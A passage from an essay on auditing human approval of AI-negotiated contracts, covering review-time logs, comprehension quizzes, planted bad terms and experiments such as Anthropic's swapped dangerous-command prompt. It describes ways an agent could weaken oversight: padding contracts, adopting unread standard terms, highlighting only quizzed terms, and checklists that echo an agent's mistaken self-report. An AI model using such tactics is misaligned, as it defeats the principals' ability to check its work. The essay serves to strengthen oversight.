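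De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "true baseline" for either measure, because nobody knows how long a proper review takes or what share of the affidavits deserved approval. They still conclude that judges did not read many warrants carefully or in full, and the reading-time floor supports the claim that many were not read in full. It is much less clear how many bad warrants judges approved. The researchers read 231 approved applications chosen at random and found several with a weak basis. In one, officers who had found a stolen gun in two people's car requested their DNA without explaining why it was relevant. Most of the flaws were milder, such as missing addresses and bad grammar.

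A firm can build the baseline that Utah lacks by timing the independent readers who review a random sample of contracts to estimate the base rate of objectionable ones. If they need 12 minutes on average to review a type of contract properly, that is a better yardstick than any general reading speed.

Judges also took much longer to deny a request than to approve one, with medians of 6:54 and 2:50. They may slow down when something looks wrong, but the time for a denial also includes giving a reason, which is required. Approval software can separate review time from writing time by recording when the approver starts to write an objection.

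### A merger that nobody had read

Courts have treated haste as evidence too. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had been grossly negligent in agreeing to sell it, even though the price was well above the market price of the shares. The directors met at short notice, heard a twenty-minute talk from the chairman, Jerome Van Gorkom, and approved the merger after about two hours. Copies of the agreement arrived too late for them to study. Van Gorkom signed it that evening at a social event, and neither he nor any other director had read it. The shareholders' later vote in favour did not excuse the directors, because the shareholders hadn't received all the material facts.

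The directors' two hours would have passed many reading-time tests. But they didn't have the document during that time, which was more damaging, and a log of pages opened would have shown this immediately. One of the dissenting judges argued that the directors had long experience and knew the company intimately. People defend fast judges with the same argument, but the directors couldn't learn what was in an agreement they hadn't seen from their knowledge of the company.

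A quick approval is weaker evidence of poor review when the reviewer had the document. In 2020, Louisville police shot and killed Breonna Taylor in her home while carrying out a search warrant. According to press reports cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, the judge who approved it signed five such warrants in twelve minutes. That averages 2 minutes and 24 seconds each, only about half a minute quicker than the median approval in Utah. Investigators later found that the police had lied in the application. A slower reading might not have exposed the lie, but it might have raised doubts about letting officers enter without knocking, since the affidavit had little or no evidence to justify it.

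### What longer review shows

To find out whether longer review catches more faults, researchers need to know which documents are faulty. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) planted the faults. The researchers gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers told participants in advance that the checks covered only basic functionality. The experiment is only a rough model of approving a contract, because it concerned code and participants could repair what the agent produced as well as question it.

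Of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result, participants fixed the defect in 28 and missed it in 43. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The clock ran until the participant handed over the finished code, so the 10.8 minutes include time spent repairing the defect after finding it. The extra time may therefore be partly a result of detection rather than its cause, and five more minutes of scrutiny would not necessarily have caught more defects. Difficulty also mattered, since participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another.

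Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign that they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only in comparisons between one person's own ratings. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. A participant who generally gave high ratings was not necessarily more careful than one who gave low ratings. The same may be true of contract approvers, so an auditor would do better to look for changes in a manager's own habits than to rank her against her colleagues.

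Extra checking did not separate success from failure either. Participants did something beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those 65 it was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. One defect made the code ignore refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should then be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. Similarly, if a manager asks her agent "Is this contract all right?", the log will count her question, but she will learn much less than if she asks "What do we owe if we forget to cancel?"

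Participants spent 62% of their time without typing on the tasks where they fixed the defect, against 43% on those where they missed it. How fast they typed and how far they moved the cursor made no difference to whether they fixed it. The most likely explanation for the longer pauses is that reading and thinking involve no typing. But participants who asked the agent for a repair would also have stopped typing while it worked, so some of the pauses may have come after they found the defect.

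Tracking participants' eyes, pulse and breathing added little. Across all silent-defect tasks, their eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect, but the pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another. The pulse readings from their smart glasses were too noisy to use, and the heart and breathing data from their watches did not distinguish success from failure. A firm that wants evidence of careful review has little reason to track its managers' eyes or pulses.

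Attention also depended on how recently a task had visibly failed. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds for contracts, a manager's average review time over a year won't show large changes in how carefully she reviews, including any decline during a long session.

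Review time is therefore useful mainly for showing that an approver did not fully review a document, which a very short time can do if she had no other chance to read it. A long time doesn't prove a full review, because she may have spent it asking useless questions, reading the wrong part, or doing nothing.

### Faster review with a new display

Firms often want shorter reviews, and a better display may shorten them without making them worse. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies with 12 people each, using a Microsoft agent that browses the web and answers questions. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft.

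In the last study, each person judged whether the agent's answers were right, half of the time with the existing display and half with a new one. The existing display listed the agent's steps with screenshots. The new one added a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, a list of assumptions the agent had made, and links from each item to the evidence. When participants correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the existing one. The difference is uncertain because the study had so few people, and its confidence interval includes zero. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the existing one, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful improvement.

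The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, because participants wrongly rejected two of 24 with the old display and none with the new one. Responsiveness therefore rose from 46 points to 54, even though the catch rate didn't change.

The new display made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. Participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements caused the increase. They had written the checklists by hand but followed the agent's own account, so participants saw a tick even when the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement. A manager who relies on a checklist from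 her negotiating agent would run the same risk.

### Allowing for summaries

The minimum reading time should match the text the person had to read. A manager who reads a good 480-word summary needs about two minutes, so it would be unfair to hold her to the 25-minute minimum for the full contract. But her approval can then depend only on what the summary includes. If it leaves out the renewal clause, she has approved that clause without reading it, however carefully she read the summary.

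The content of the summary also matters. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because the two displays came with different tasks, but participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Similarly, an account of how the agent negotiated the supplier down from 45 cents to 38 might reassure the manager without telling her anything about renewal. A list of assumptions would serve her better if it included a line such as "Your instructions did not mention renewal; the draft renews every year."

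Someone should also check summaries against the contract itself. In the researchers' first study, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order, and believed it. The agent had added only two, and more time with the log would not have revealed the error.

Repeated wording is another good reason for a quick review. If the box firm uses the same 5,700 words in every order and only 300 change, the manager can reasonably read only the 300, which takes 75 seconds. Utah's judges made a similar case for skimming resubmitted warrants. De Figueiredo and colleagues warn that an officer may have changed more than the part the judge objected to. The firm should therefore compare the two versions with software that the negotiating agent doesn't control, and show the manager every difference.

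### Waits, idle windows and padding

Review times become easy to inflate once a firm starts judging approvers by them. The crudest method is a forced wait, in which the software locks the approve button until the minimum reading time has passed. A manager can open the contract, do something else, and approve it seconds after the button unlocks. Every review then meets the minimum, so the firm can no longer use the log to identify contracts that were approved too quickly to have been read. A cluster of approvals just after the button unlocks is a sign that people are waiting rather than reading. A forced wait may still encourage some people to read, but the firm would have to test that with planted terms, because review times will rise either way.

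Medians are a much safer measure of review time than averages, because files left open and idle inflate the recorded times even when nobody intends to deceive. In Utah, the average recorded review took almost 23 minutes, and the longest denial took 126 days. After de Figueiredo and colleagues removed 17 files that judges had kept open for more than 60 hours, the average fell to about nine minutes, still three times the median.

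Some software stops counting review time after a minute or two without input. This would leave out real reading, since a 500-word page takes just over two minutes to read at ordinary speed and requires no scrolling. A better rule is to cap the time counted for each page at a few times its reading time. With a cap of three times, a 500-word page can add about six minutes to the total, whether the reviewer studies it for half an hour or leaves it open overnight.

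Suppose the manager has five minutes to review a contract, enough to read 1,200 words at ordinary speed. She can read 60% of a 2,000-word contract. If the agents pad the same terms to 6,000 words, she can read only 20%, and an auditor who applies the floor will think she has become careless. A sudden rise in length without new obligations should therefore count against the drafting, not the approver.

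A supplier's agent can also make a contract look shorter than it is by including one sentence that adopts the supplier's 20,000-word standard terms. That sentence adds almost nothing to the word count, but binds the firm to all of those terms, which would take another 83 minutes to read. The minimum reading time therefore has to include every document that the contract adopts.

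## Scoring what the approver understood

The log doesn't show what the box firm's manager learned from a contract, however long she spent on it. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 73.9% of software practitioners said that they manually reviewed their AI agent's changes, but one participant described approving an action and then finding that the agent had done something different from what they expected. Giving people more information doesn't guarantee understanding either. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce all sell tools that can pass on the conversation history or a summary when an AI agent hands a conversation to a person, but this doesn't show that the person understood it. To find out what the manager understood, someone has to ask her questions with known answers.

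### Why the test should not be a gate

If a firm locked the approve button until the manager answered correctly, everyone who approved would have passed, so the scores couldn't separate careful approvers from careless ones. The questions would also change the review, because a manager who is asked about cancellation will look for the cancellation clause. That may help her with this contract, but her score wouldn't measure how she reviews contracts that come without a quiz.

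It is better to pick agreements at random, perhaps one in ten, and question the approver just after she decides but before the decision takes effect. The sample should include drafts she refused. She then sees the right answers and can change her decision if she misunderstood something important. In a Danish study, *Recruiting to Clinical Trials on the Telephone*, participants similarly received a questionnaire two days after hearing about the trial, and the correct answers once they had finished it.

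### Four kinds of question

Questions about the renewal clause in the manager's contract can test four things:

- Recall of the term: "Does this contract renew automatically?"
- Its meaning in plain words: "What does 'renews for successive annual terms' mean?"
- What it implies in a stated situation: "The contract renews on 1 March. On 15 January you find a cheaper supplier. What will you still owe the old one?" (The ninety-day deadline to cancel was 1 December, so the firm must buy another 50,000 boxes for $19,000.)
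- What the approver gave up: "What did your agent concede to get the price down to 38 cents?" The answer key for this one comes from the negotiation record, since a contract rarely explains why its terms are there.

The question about January bears most directly on genuine ratification, because the manager can hardly object to the renewal clause if she doesn't know what it could cost her. The question about concessions matters when her objection depends on what she gets in return. She might accept renewal for two cents off each box, which saves $1,000 a year, but reject it without a concession.

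Testing recall and plain meaning is a poor substitute for asking the January question, but if the manager gets that question wrong, these tests help show whether she never noticed the clause, couldn't follow its wording, or couldn't apply it. *Read But Not Understood?* (Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roseanna Sommers gave people a 28-page bank account agreement to read as they normally would. Fewer than 5% recalled that it mentioned arbitration, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and fewer than 1% fully grasped what that meant for them.

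### What patients understand

Since at least 1980, medical researchers have measured how well people understand what they consent to. Joffe and colleagues developed one of the standard instruments, the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire. *Informed consent in oncology clinical trials* describes 20 questions that test what patients know about the research and 14 on which they rate their own understanding. The questions cover the eight elements that US regulations require on a consent form, including risks, alternative treatments and the right to refuse. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* notes that two earlier reviews praised how the developers described and validated the questionnaire.

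For each factual statement, patients choose "agree", "unsure" or "disagree". *Participants’ understanding of a randomized controlled trial (RCT) through informed consent procedures* describes a 16-item Japanese version that gives 100 points for a correct answer, 50 for "unsure" and 0 for a wrong one, then averages the points. A patient who ticks at random will therefore score about 50. Four of the 16 statements are worded so that "disagree" is correct, to counter the habit of agreeing with everything. But if "agree" is correct for the other twelve, a patient who agrees with all 16 still scores 75. A firm that borrows this format should make "disagree" the right answer to half of its questions, which would lower that patient's score to 50.

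Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies of people who had agreed to join clinical trials, or whose parents or guardians had agreed for them. They estimated the share who understood each element:

| Element | Share who understood |
|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| That they were taking part in research | 74.7% |
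| That taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% |
| Alternative treatment if they withdrew | 64.1% |
| That the trial was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| That the treatment might not help them | 62.4% |
| Able to name at least one risk | 54.9% |
| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Random assignment to a treatment | 52.1% |

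The studies varied widely, so these estimates are rough. For example, the 95% confidence interval for random assignment runs from 41% to 63%.

The average of these figures is about 65%, but far fewer patients understood everything. If only 52% understood random assignment, no more than 52% can have understood all thirteen elements. *The reality of informed consent*, a later review, concludes that only a small minority clearly and accurately understood every aspect. An average score for contracts would hide the same kind of gap, so a firm should report a score for each type of term.

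Patients did worse on several elements when they answered in their own words than when they chose from a list, and Tam and colleagues suspect that the lists led researchers to overestimate understanding. The later the researchers asked, the less likely patients were to be able to name a risk.

### Correcting for guesses

Suppose the manager answers a set of questions with four options each. If she knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, she will be right on all of those she knows and a quarter of the others. Her share correct is therefore k + (1 − k)/4, which rearranges to:

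k = (share correct − 0.25) / 0.75

If she gets 70% right, the formula estimates that she knew 60%. With five options, the 0.25 becomes 0.20 and the 0.75 becomes 0.80.

This correction assumes that people guess blindly, which they rarely do. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, and practising lawyers were right 59% of the time. Under the formula, those scores would mean that the ordinary readers knew a third of the terms and the lawyers knew 45%, although nobody had shown them any of those terms. They inferred the answers from the rest of the contract and from their experience of other deals.

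### People who never saw the agreement

A firm can estimate how much an approver's review added to her understanding by putting the questions she answered to people with similar experience who never saw the agreement. The estimate is how much higher her score is than theirs.

Schwarcz and colleagues used this design with 2,440 US homeowners. Each read short descriptions of losses and judged whether a typical insurance policy would cover them. A random 1,466 of them also saw the relevant passage from the most common American policy, and the other 974 relied on what they already believed. These are the estimated shares who judged correctly:

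| Loss | Correct answer | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earthquake damages the house | Not covered | 39% | 72% |
| An earthquake starts a fire | Covered | 62% | 37% |
| A customer slips outside a home business | Not covered | 48% | 64% |
| A friend slips at a small gathering | Covered | 52% | 66% |
| Hidden termites make a deck collapse | Not covered | 39% | 20% |
| Termites the owner knew about make a deck collapse | Not covered | 59% | 60% |
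| A faulty switch starts a fire | Covered | 53% | 21% |

Seeing the text helped in three cases, hurt in three and made no difference in one, probably because people stopped reading carefully once they thought they had the answer. The earthquake passage first excludes earthquake damage, and restores cover for a fire that follows only in its last line. Schwarcz and colleagues call this explanation speculative, but it fits their results well, because the same passage helped people with the earthquake damage and misled them about the fire.

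Two of the five points on the answer scale counted as correct, so someone answering at random would have been right 40% of the time. Only 21% of participants were right about the faulty switch, which gives a score of about −32% after correcting for guessing. The score should stay negative, because rounding it up to zero would hide that the text misled participants.

The same comparison works for the box firm. Suppose the manager answers one four-option question of each kind on 20 contracts, and a large group of colleagues who never saw the contracts answer the same questions:

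| Kind of question | Manager correct | Colleagues correct | Manager, corrected | Colleagues, corrected | Added by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 18 of 20 | 40% | 87% | 20% | 67 points |
| Plain meaning | 16 of 20 | 60% | 73% | 47% | 27 points |
| Implication | 11 of 20 | 45% | 40% | 27% | 13 points |
| What she gave up | 8 of 20 | 35% | 20% | 13% | 7 points |

Most of what her review added was the ability to remember which terms were in the contract, although her total of 53 out of 80 would look respectable. Her colleagues did well on plain meaning because anyone who knows contract language can explain a quoted phrase without seeing the contract. On implications, she scored 55% and her colleagues scored 45%, but the gain could easily be luck. With only 20 questions, the 95% interval around her score runs from about 34% to 74%, which includes her colleagues' score. Halving its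 width would take about four times as many questions.

### Confidence beside each answer

A manager who misunderstands a clause but is sure of her answer has no reason to ask anyone about it, so the test should record how confident she is in each answer. The coding experiment on review time found that people can stay confident while missing defects, and reading a contract can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

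This happened with the earthquake fire. Of the homeowners who hadn't seen the policy, 46% were very or extremely confident in their judgement, compared with 55% of those who had. Combining these figures with the accuracy of the confident people in each group gives the share who were both confident and wrong, which was about 14% of those without the text and about 30% of those with it.

Confidence is still somewhat informative. In six of the seven cases, among people who had seen the policy, the more confident were right more often. A firm can check whether this holds for its own approvers by asking them how sure they are, as a percentage. If the manager says she is 80% sure on average and gets 55% right, she is overconfident by 25 points and probably isn't asking for help as often as she should.

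### Summaries and simplified text

Many approvers will see an AI-written summary or simplified version. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google (2025) tested how much simplification helps. They used Gemini models to simplify 31 difficult passages and randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the originals, the simplified versions or both. Readers of the originals answered 44.3% of the five-option questions correctly, and readers of the simplified versions 48.2%. After correction for guessing, scores rose from about 30% to 35%. The improvement was 3.5 points for legal passages and 14.6 for biomedical ones. Even with simpler text, people got more than half of the questions wrong, though the models were several generations older than today's and newer ones may do better.

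Guidroz and colleagues let some readers look back at the passage while they answered, but not others. Accuracy was up to about nine points lower without the text, though simplification helped both groups about equally. They also found in a pilot that with long passages, the test became a search for information. The manager should answer without the contract in front of her, because otherwise she might read the renewal clause for the first time during the test.

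A summary can improve understanding of the terms it includes much more than of those it omits. In the first experiment in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), people saw the checkout page for a T-shirt and then answered eight questions about the shop's terms, earning a small payment for each correct answer. Some saw only a link to the terms. Others also saw a summary of four key terms, and they scored 80.7% higher on questions about those terms. On the remaining terms, a summary in question-and-answer form raised scores by 7.7%, and one with icons made no clear difference. The measured benefit therefore depends on how many questions concern the summarised terms. After its first two experiments, the team started asking participants how confident they were in their understanding, because it suspected that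 some displays made people think they understood more than they did.

### Understanding without control

A high score doesn't show that an approval is genuine, because people may understand a bad term and accept it anyway. Tam and colleagues found that participants in low-income countries were less likely to understand that they could refuse or withdraw, and suggest that some patients may be afraid to refuse because their doctor might disapprove. Some consent researchers therefore measure pressure directly. According to *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent*, the interview called the Brief Informed Consent Evaluation Protocol covers pressure to take part and what care patients would get if they refused.

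A low score doesn't prove a rubber stamp either. The manager may send back any draft she can't follow, which is a sensible rule for someone who isn't a lawyer. She may also rely on the firm's lawyer. Her approval then depends on his understanding of the content, so he should answer the questions. *Why ‘understanding’ of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* makes the more radical argument that it can sometimes be ethical for people to take part in research without understanding it.

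Comparing scores with decisions helps show why bad terms get approved. Suppose independent re-reading finds 20 objectionable drafts among those the manager decided on, and her answers show that she understood the bad term in 15 of them. She refused 5 of those 15, and 2 of the other 5 because they confused her, so her catch rate is 7 out of 20, or 35%. If clearer drafting made her understand the bad term in all 20 and she still refused only a third of them, her catch rate would be 33%. Training her to read contracts would be a waste of money, since her main problem is that she understands bad terms and approves them.

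The firm then needs to know why she approved the other ten. She may have had no other supplier, or she may approve out of habit. She may also have knowingly accepted the term for a better price, which her answer about what she gave up would help to show. In that case, the re-readers may have been wrong to call the draft objectionable. Asking for her reasons is less reliable, because people will defend choices they did not make. The firm could instead check whether other suppliers were available and what happened the last time she refused a deal.

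### Inflating the score

The people who write the questions can decide the result. A vendor whose agent writes both the summary and the quiz can limit the quiz to what the summary covers. Only 79 of the 135 data sets in the consent meta-analysis report whether the interviewers were investigators in the trial itself. For contracts, someone outside the deal should write the questions from the full text and the negotiation record, and a second person should answer them without seeing the key. Even experts can get the key wrong. Schwarcz and colleagues first marked the collapse from hidden termites as covered, and changed their key after AI models pointed to a clause they had missed. I give the termite result less weight than the others because two specialists in insurance law initially made the same error as most of the homeowners.

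An AI system can write questions for every contract, but people need to check a sample. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that users of coding agents understood less than chatbot users on three of four types of question. The researchers also compared the AI-written questions for the two groups. They found that two of the 50 code-reasoning questions they checked for chatbot users were about the wrong part of the program, which was too few to explain the gap.

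If the software tells the manager which answers were wrong and lets her try again, she can try each of the four options in turn and have a perfect score by the fourth attempt without reading anything. Only her first attempt should count, and any later test should use new questions.

If an agent knows which terms the test covers, it can highlight those and leave the rest in the small print. The T-shirt experiment suggests this tactic would work very well. The tester should choose terms at random from the whole contract after the agent finishes the summary, and report the scores for highlighted and unhighlighted terms separately.

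The manager could also ask an AI assistant for the answers. Arbel and Hoffman's language models recovered 88% of the missing terms from the rest of the contract, so an assistant with the full text would have little trouble. A short conversation is much harder to fake if the manager has neither an assistant nor the contract. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) asked participants to explain aloud what an agent had done and why, then coded whether they mentioned a step, explained the mechanism, spotted an error or cited a specific value. The same method would work for scoring a manager's explanation of how to get out of a renewal. Written answers may be less useful, since many in the Google pilot were too short to score.

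A tester can get good results by asking about terms that nobody disputes. Arbel and Hoffman's models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Questions about delivery addresses and standard payment periods will therefore produce high scores from people who haven't read the contract. The consent studies may have a milder version of this problem, because researchers tested the best-understood elements most often. The firm should drop any question that most of the comparison group answers correctly, and replace it with one about a term that changed during the bargaining, departs from the firm's usual contracts, or matters to the principal's plans. The Language Interaction Lab (2026) studied 20 people reading real terms of service and found that they didn't try to understand everything,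 and cared most about the terms that affected how they meant to use the service. For the box firm, that means more questions about cancelling and fewer about the address for notices.

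## Planting altered terms to see whether approvers catch them

Nobody can be sure which ordinary agreements an approver should have stopped, so an auditor can only infer her catch rate from her refusals, review times and quiz scores. A tester who plants a bad term knows that the approver should refuse that draft. If the tester alters 50 drafts to include a term that the box firm would refuse, and the manager stops 30 of them, she has caught 60%. In the equation R = bC + (1 − b)F, the tester chooses the base rate b and can measure the catch rate C and the false-refusal rate F separately.

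Independent readers can also estimate a catch rate from ordinary drafts, but they need to read more drafts as agents improve. If 2% of drafts are objectionable, they have to read about 2,500 to find 50.

### Running the test

The tester first has to find out which terms the principal would refuse. At the box firm, the tester should ask the finance director as well as the purchasing manager, who may not know everything the firm objects to. The questions should spell out consequences, such as "Would you accept an order that commits the firm to another $19,000 of boxes if nobody cancels by 1 December?", because people may not react to a phrase like "successive annual terms". The tester should ask months ahead and mix these questions with others, or the manager will be watching for renewal clauses during the test.

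Next, the tester takes a real draft and changes one term, for instance by turning a one-time order into one that renews every year. The tester also changes anything else in the contract that depends on that term, because otherwise the manager may notice only that two clauses contradict each other. If she reads a summary first, the tester must decide whether to alter that too. Altering both documents tests whether she objects to a bad term that the summary states, while altering only the contract tests whether she notices that the summary omits it.

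A random-number generator should choose which drafts to alter. All drafts should go to the manager through the same software, so that altered ones don't arrive later or in a different font.

Keeping a planted term out of the final contract takes some care. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, only the text on the screen changed, so approving a dangerous command didn't run it. If a firm did the same with a contract and restored the original after approval, it would be bound by a text its manager had never seen. The software should instead hold her decision on the altered draft, then show her the real one to decide on. It must also hold refusals, or the supplier will receive a complaint about a clause it never proposed. The second review takes time, so deals that close the same afternoon are poor candidates for a test.

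The tester then records whether the manager approved, refused or returned the draft, and any objection she made. She may have stopped the draft for a reason other than the altered term, so a colleague who sees only her objection and that term can judge whether they match.

The tester should debrief the manager quickly, ideally before she rings the supplier to complain. The tester shows her the altered term and asks whether she noticed it. If she did and thought the price justified it, the draft may not have been objectionable, and the tester should consider leaving it out of the count. But people who missed a term have a reason to claim they accepted it knowingly, so the tester should check her claim against what she said at the start.

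### Consent and trust

These tests involve some deception. In an experiment reported in Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, the researchers told participants they were evaluating a social network before its launch, but the network didn't exist. Their university's ethics process had approved the deception. Anthropic's participants knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour.

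A firm can tell its approvers once that it occasionally plants altered terms, blocks them from taking effect and reveals them afterwards, without saying when it will do so. Employees can't easily refuse, so this is closer to notice than to consent. Giving approvers a say in who sees the scores and what the firm may use them for would help.

Announcing the tests will probably make people read more carefully. This is acceptable if a firm tests all year, because the extra care becomes part of ordinary work. If it tests for one month and then stops, the result will overstate how carefully people read during the other eleven.

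Tests can also damage the review they measure. A manager who has seen several planted terms may approve a strange clause in a real contract because she assumes it is another test and won't take effect. She may also lose trust in a supplier whose draft the tester altered, or in an employer that keeps trying to trick her. The firm can reduce these harms by debriefing people promptly and keeping individual scores out of pay decisions, but it can't eliminate them, so it should plant no more terms than it needs.

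### One dangerous command in each session

For Anthropic's experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the participant approved it.

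Participants blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated checker that Anthropic was making the default blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that participants approved and missed 6 that they blocked. Neither blocked the remaining 110. Participants' blocking rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat.

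Some of the 143 refusals may have been unrelated to danger. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the harmless prompts in the experiment, but users reject about 3% of prompts in ordinary use. If participants refused harmless prompts at that rate, their responsiveness was about 11 points overall and about 2 points after 50 prompts, which is very close to rubber-stamping.

The fall from 17% to 5% may overstate how much any individual tires. Each participant saw only one swapped prompt, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts before the swap may have been clicking faster from the start. With only one swap per participant, we also can't tell whether one participant in seven was reliably careful or everyone was careful one time in seven.

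Anthropic's interest in a low human score matters here too, because whoever picks the commands can make either people or the checker look better. That choice matters much more than chance, which would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way in a sample this large. The gap between 14% and 89% is therefore less certain than the finding that most participants approved a clearly dangerous command.

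The setting may have lowered the human score too, because participants had nothing of their own at risk, unlike a developer who could lose a week's work by approving a destructive command on her own project. Knowing that they were being evaluated probably raised it. Anthropic's data from real sessions point in the same direction as the experiment, though with a smaller gap. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. But an AI model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do different work from those who use the checker.

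A command is also much shorter than a contract, and developers may see dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day, so we can't use the 13.6% to estimate how often a purchasing manager would catch a bad clause. The decline over a session is more relevant to her, especially if her agent sends her small orders all day.

### A kidney in the terms of service

The closest test on an actual agreement used NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The first study, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016), showed 543 people terms of service under which they would give the company their first-born child as payment. The terms also allowed NameDrop to share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. The paper reports that 93% of participants accepted the terms and 98% missed these clauses.

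Their later study repeated the test with 500 people aged 50 or over. The new payment clause required every user to hand over a kidney within six months and pay for the surgery. Anyone without one to spare had to give up another body part, such as a hand or an eyeball. The terms ran to 4,741 words, and the median participant had them open for 32 seconds, long enough to read only 7% of them even at 650 words a minute.

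Of the 500 participants, 417 accepted the terms and 83 refused, so a tester who counted every refusal as a catch would report a catch rate of 16.6%. But only four participants (0.8%) mentioned the organs when Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked them to describe any concerns about the policies. Most of those who refused probably had some other reason. The people who refused hadn't spent significantly longer on the terms than the people who accepted.

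The study didn't test the terms without the kidney clause, so we can't calculate a false-refusal rate from it. If about 16% of people would have refused ordinary terms from an unknown website, responsiveness was close to zero. The count of four may be slightly low, because some participants could have noticed the clause but taken it for a joke or not bothered to type anything.

Approving NameDrop's terms was also much less serious than approving a purchase. Participants thought they were reviewing a website, the researchers had told them they could delete the account afterwards, and the survey continued even if they declined. Nobody had negotiated the terms on their behalf. A manager who spends her firm's money has more reason to read, so her catch rate is probably well above 0.8%. But even a term as objectionable as the kidney clause went unnoticed by people who didn't read far enough to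 reach it.

### Thirty catches out of fifty

Suppose the box firm runs its test with altered and clean drafts, and the manager stops 30 of 50 plants. Her catch rate of 60% is an estimate from a small sample. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which copes better with small samples than the usual textbook formula. For a proportion p out of n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

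centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 50, the centre is 0.593 and the half-width is 0.131, so the interval runs from about 46% to 72%. The firm can be fairly sure that she misses more than a quarter of the planted terms, but it can't tell whether she catches most of them. If she caught 120 out of 200, the interval would narrow to 53% to 67%.

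Clean drafts supply the false-refusal rate. Suppose the manager and a more nervous colleague each review 50 planted drafts and 100 clean ones:

| Approver | Planted drafts stopped | Clean drafts stopped | Catch rate | False-refusal rate | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 30 of 50 | 6 of 100 | 60% | 6% | 54 points |
| Colleague | 30 of 50 | 55 of 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

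Without the clean drafts, the manager and the colleague would look equally good at catching altered terms. The colleague sends back more than half of all drafts and barely distinguishes good ones from bad. The manager's responsiveness is 54 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 39 to 67, so she is clearly responding to something in the drafts.

The agent may have negotiated a bad term into a draft that the tester left alone, so independent readers should check the unaltered drafts too. If they find that 5 of the 100 were objectionable and the manager stopped 2 of those, her false-refusal rate is 4 out of 95, or 4.2%, instead of 6%.

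Testers should keep two counts of catches, one of all refusals and returns of altered drafts and one of only those where the approver named the planted term. The first count should be compared with refusals of clean drafts, which have no planted term to name. The second protects against the NameDrop problem. If the first count is much larger than the second, the approver is stopping bad drafts for reasons unrelated to what is wrong with them.

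### When bad terms are rare

A busy firm could collect its 50 plants in a few weeks by altering half of the drafts. But people catch a larger share of targets when targets are more common. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that observers missed 7% of targets in a visual search when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that it also affects trained radiologists and airport security staff.

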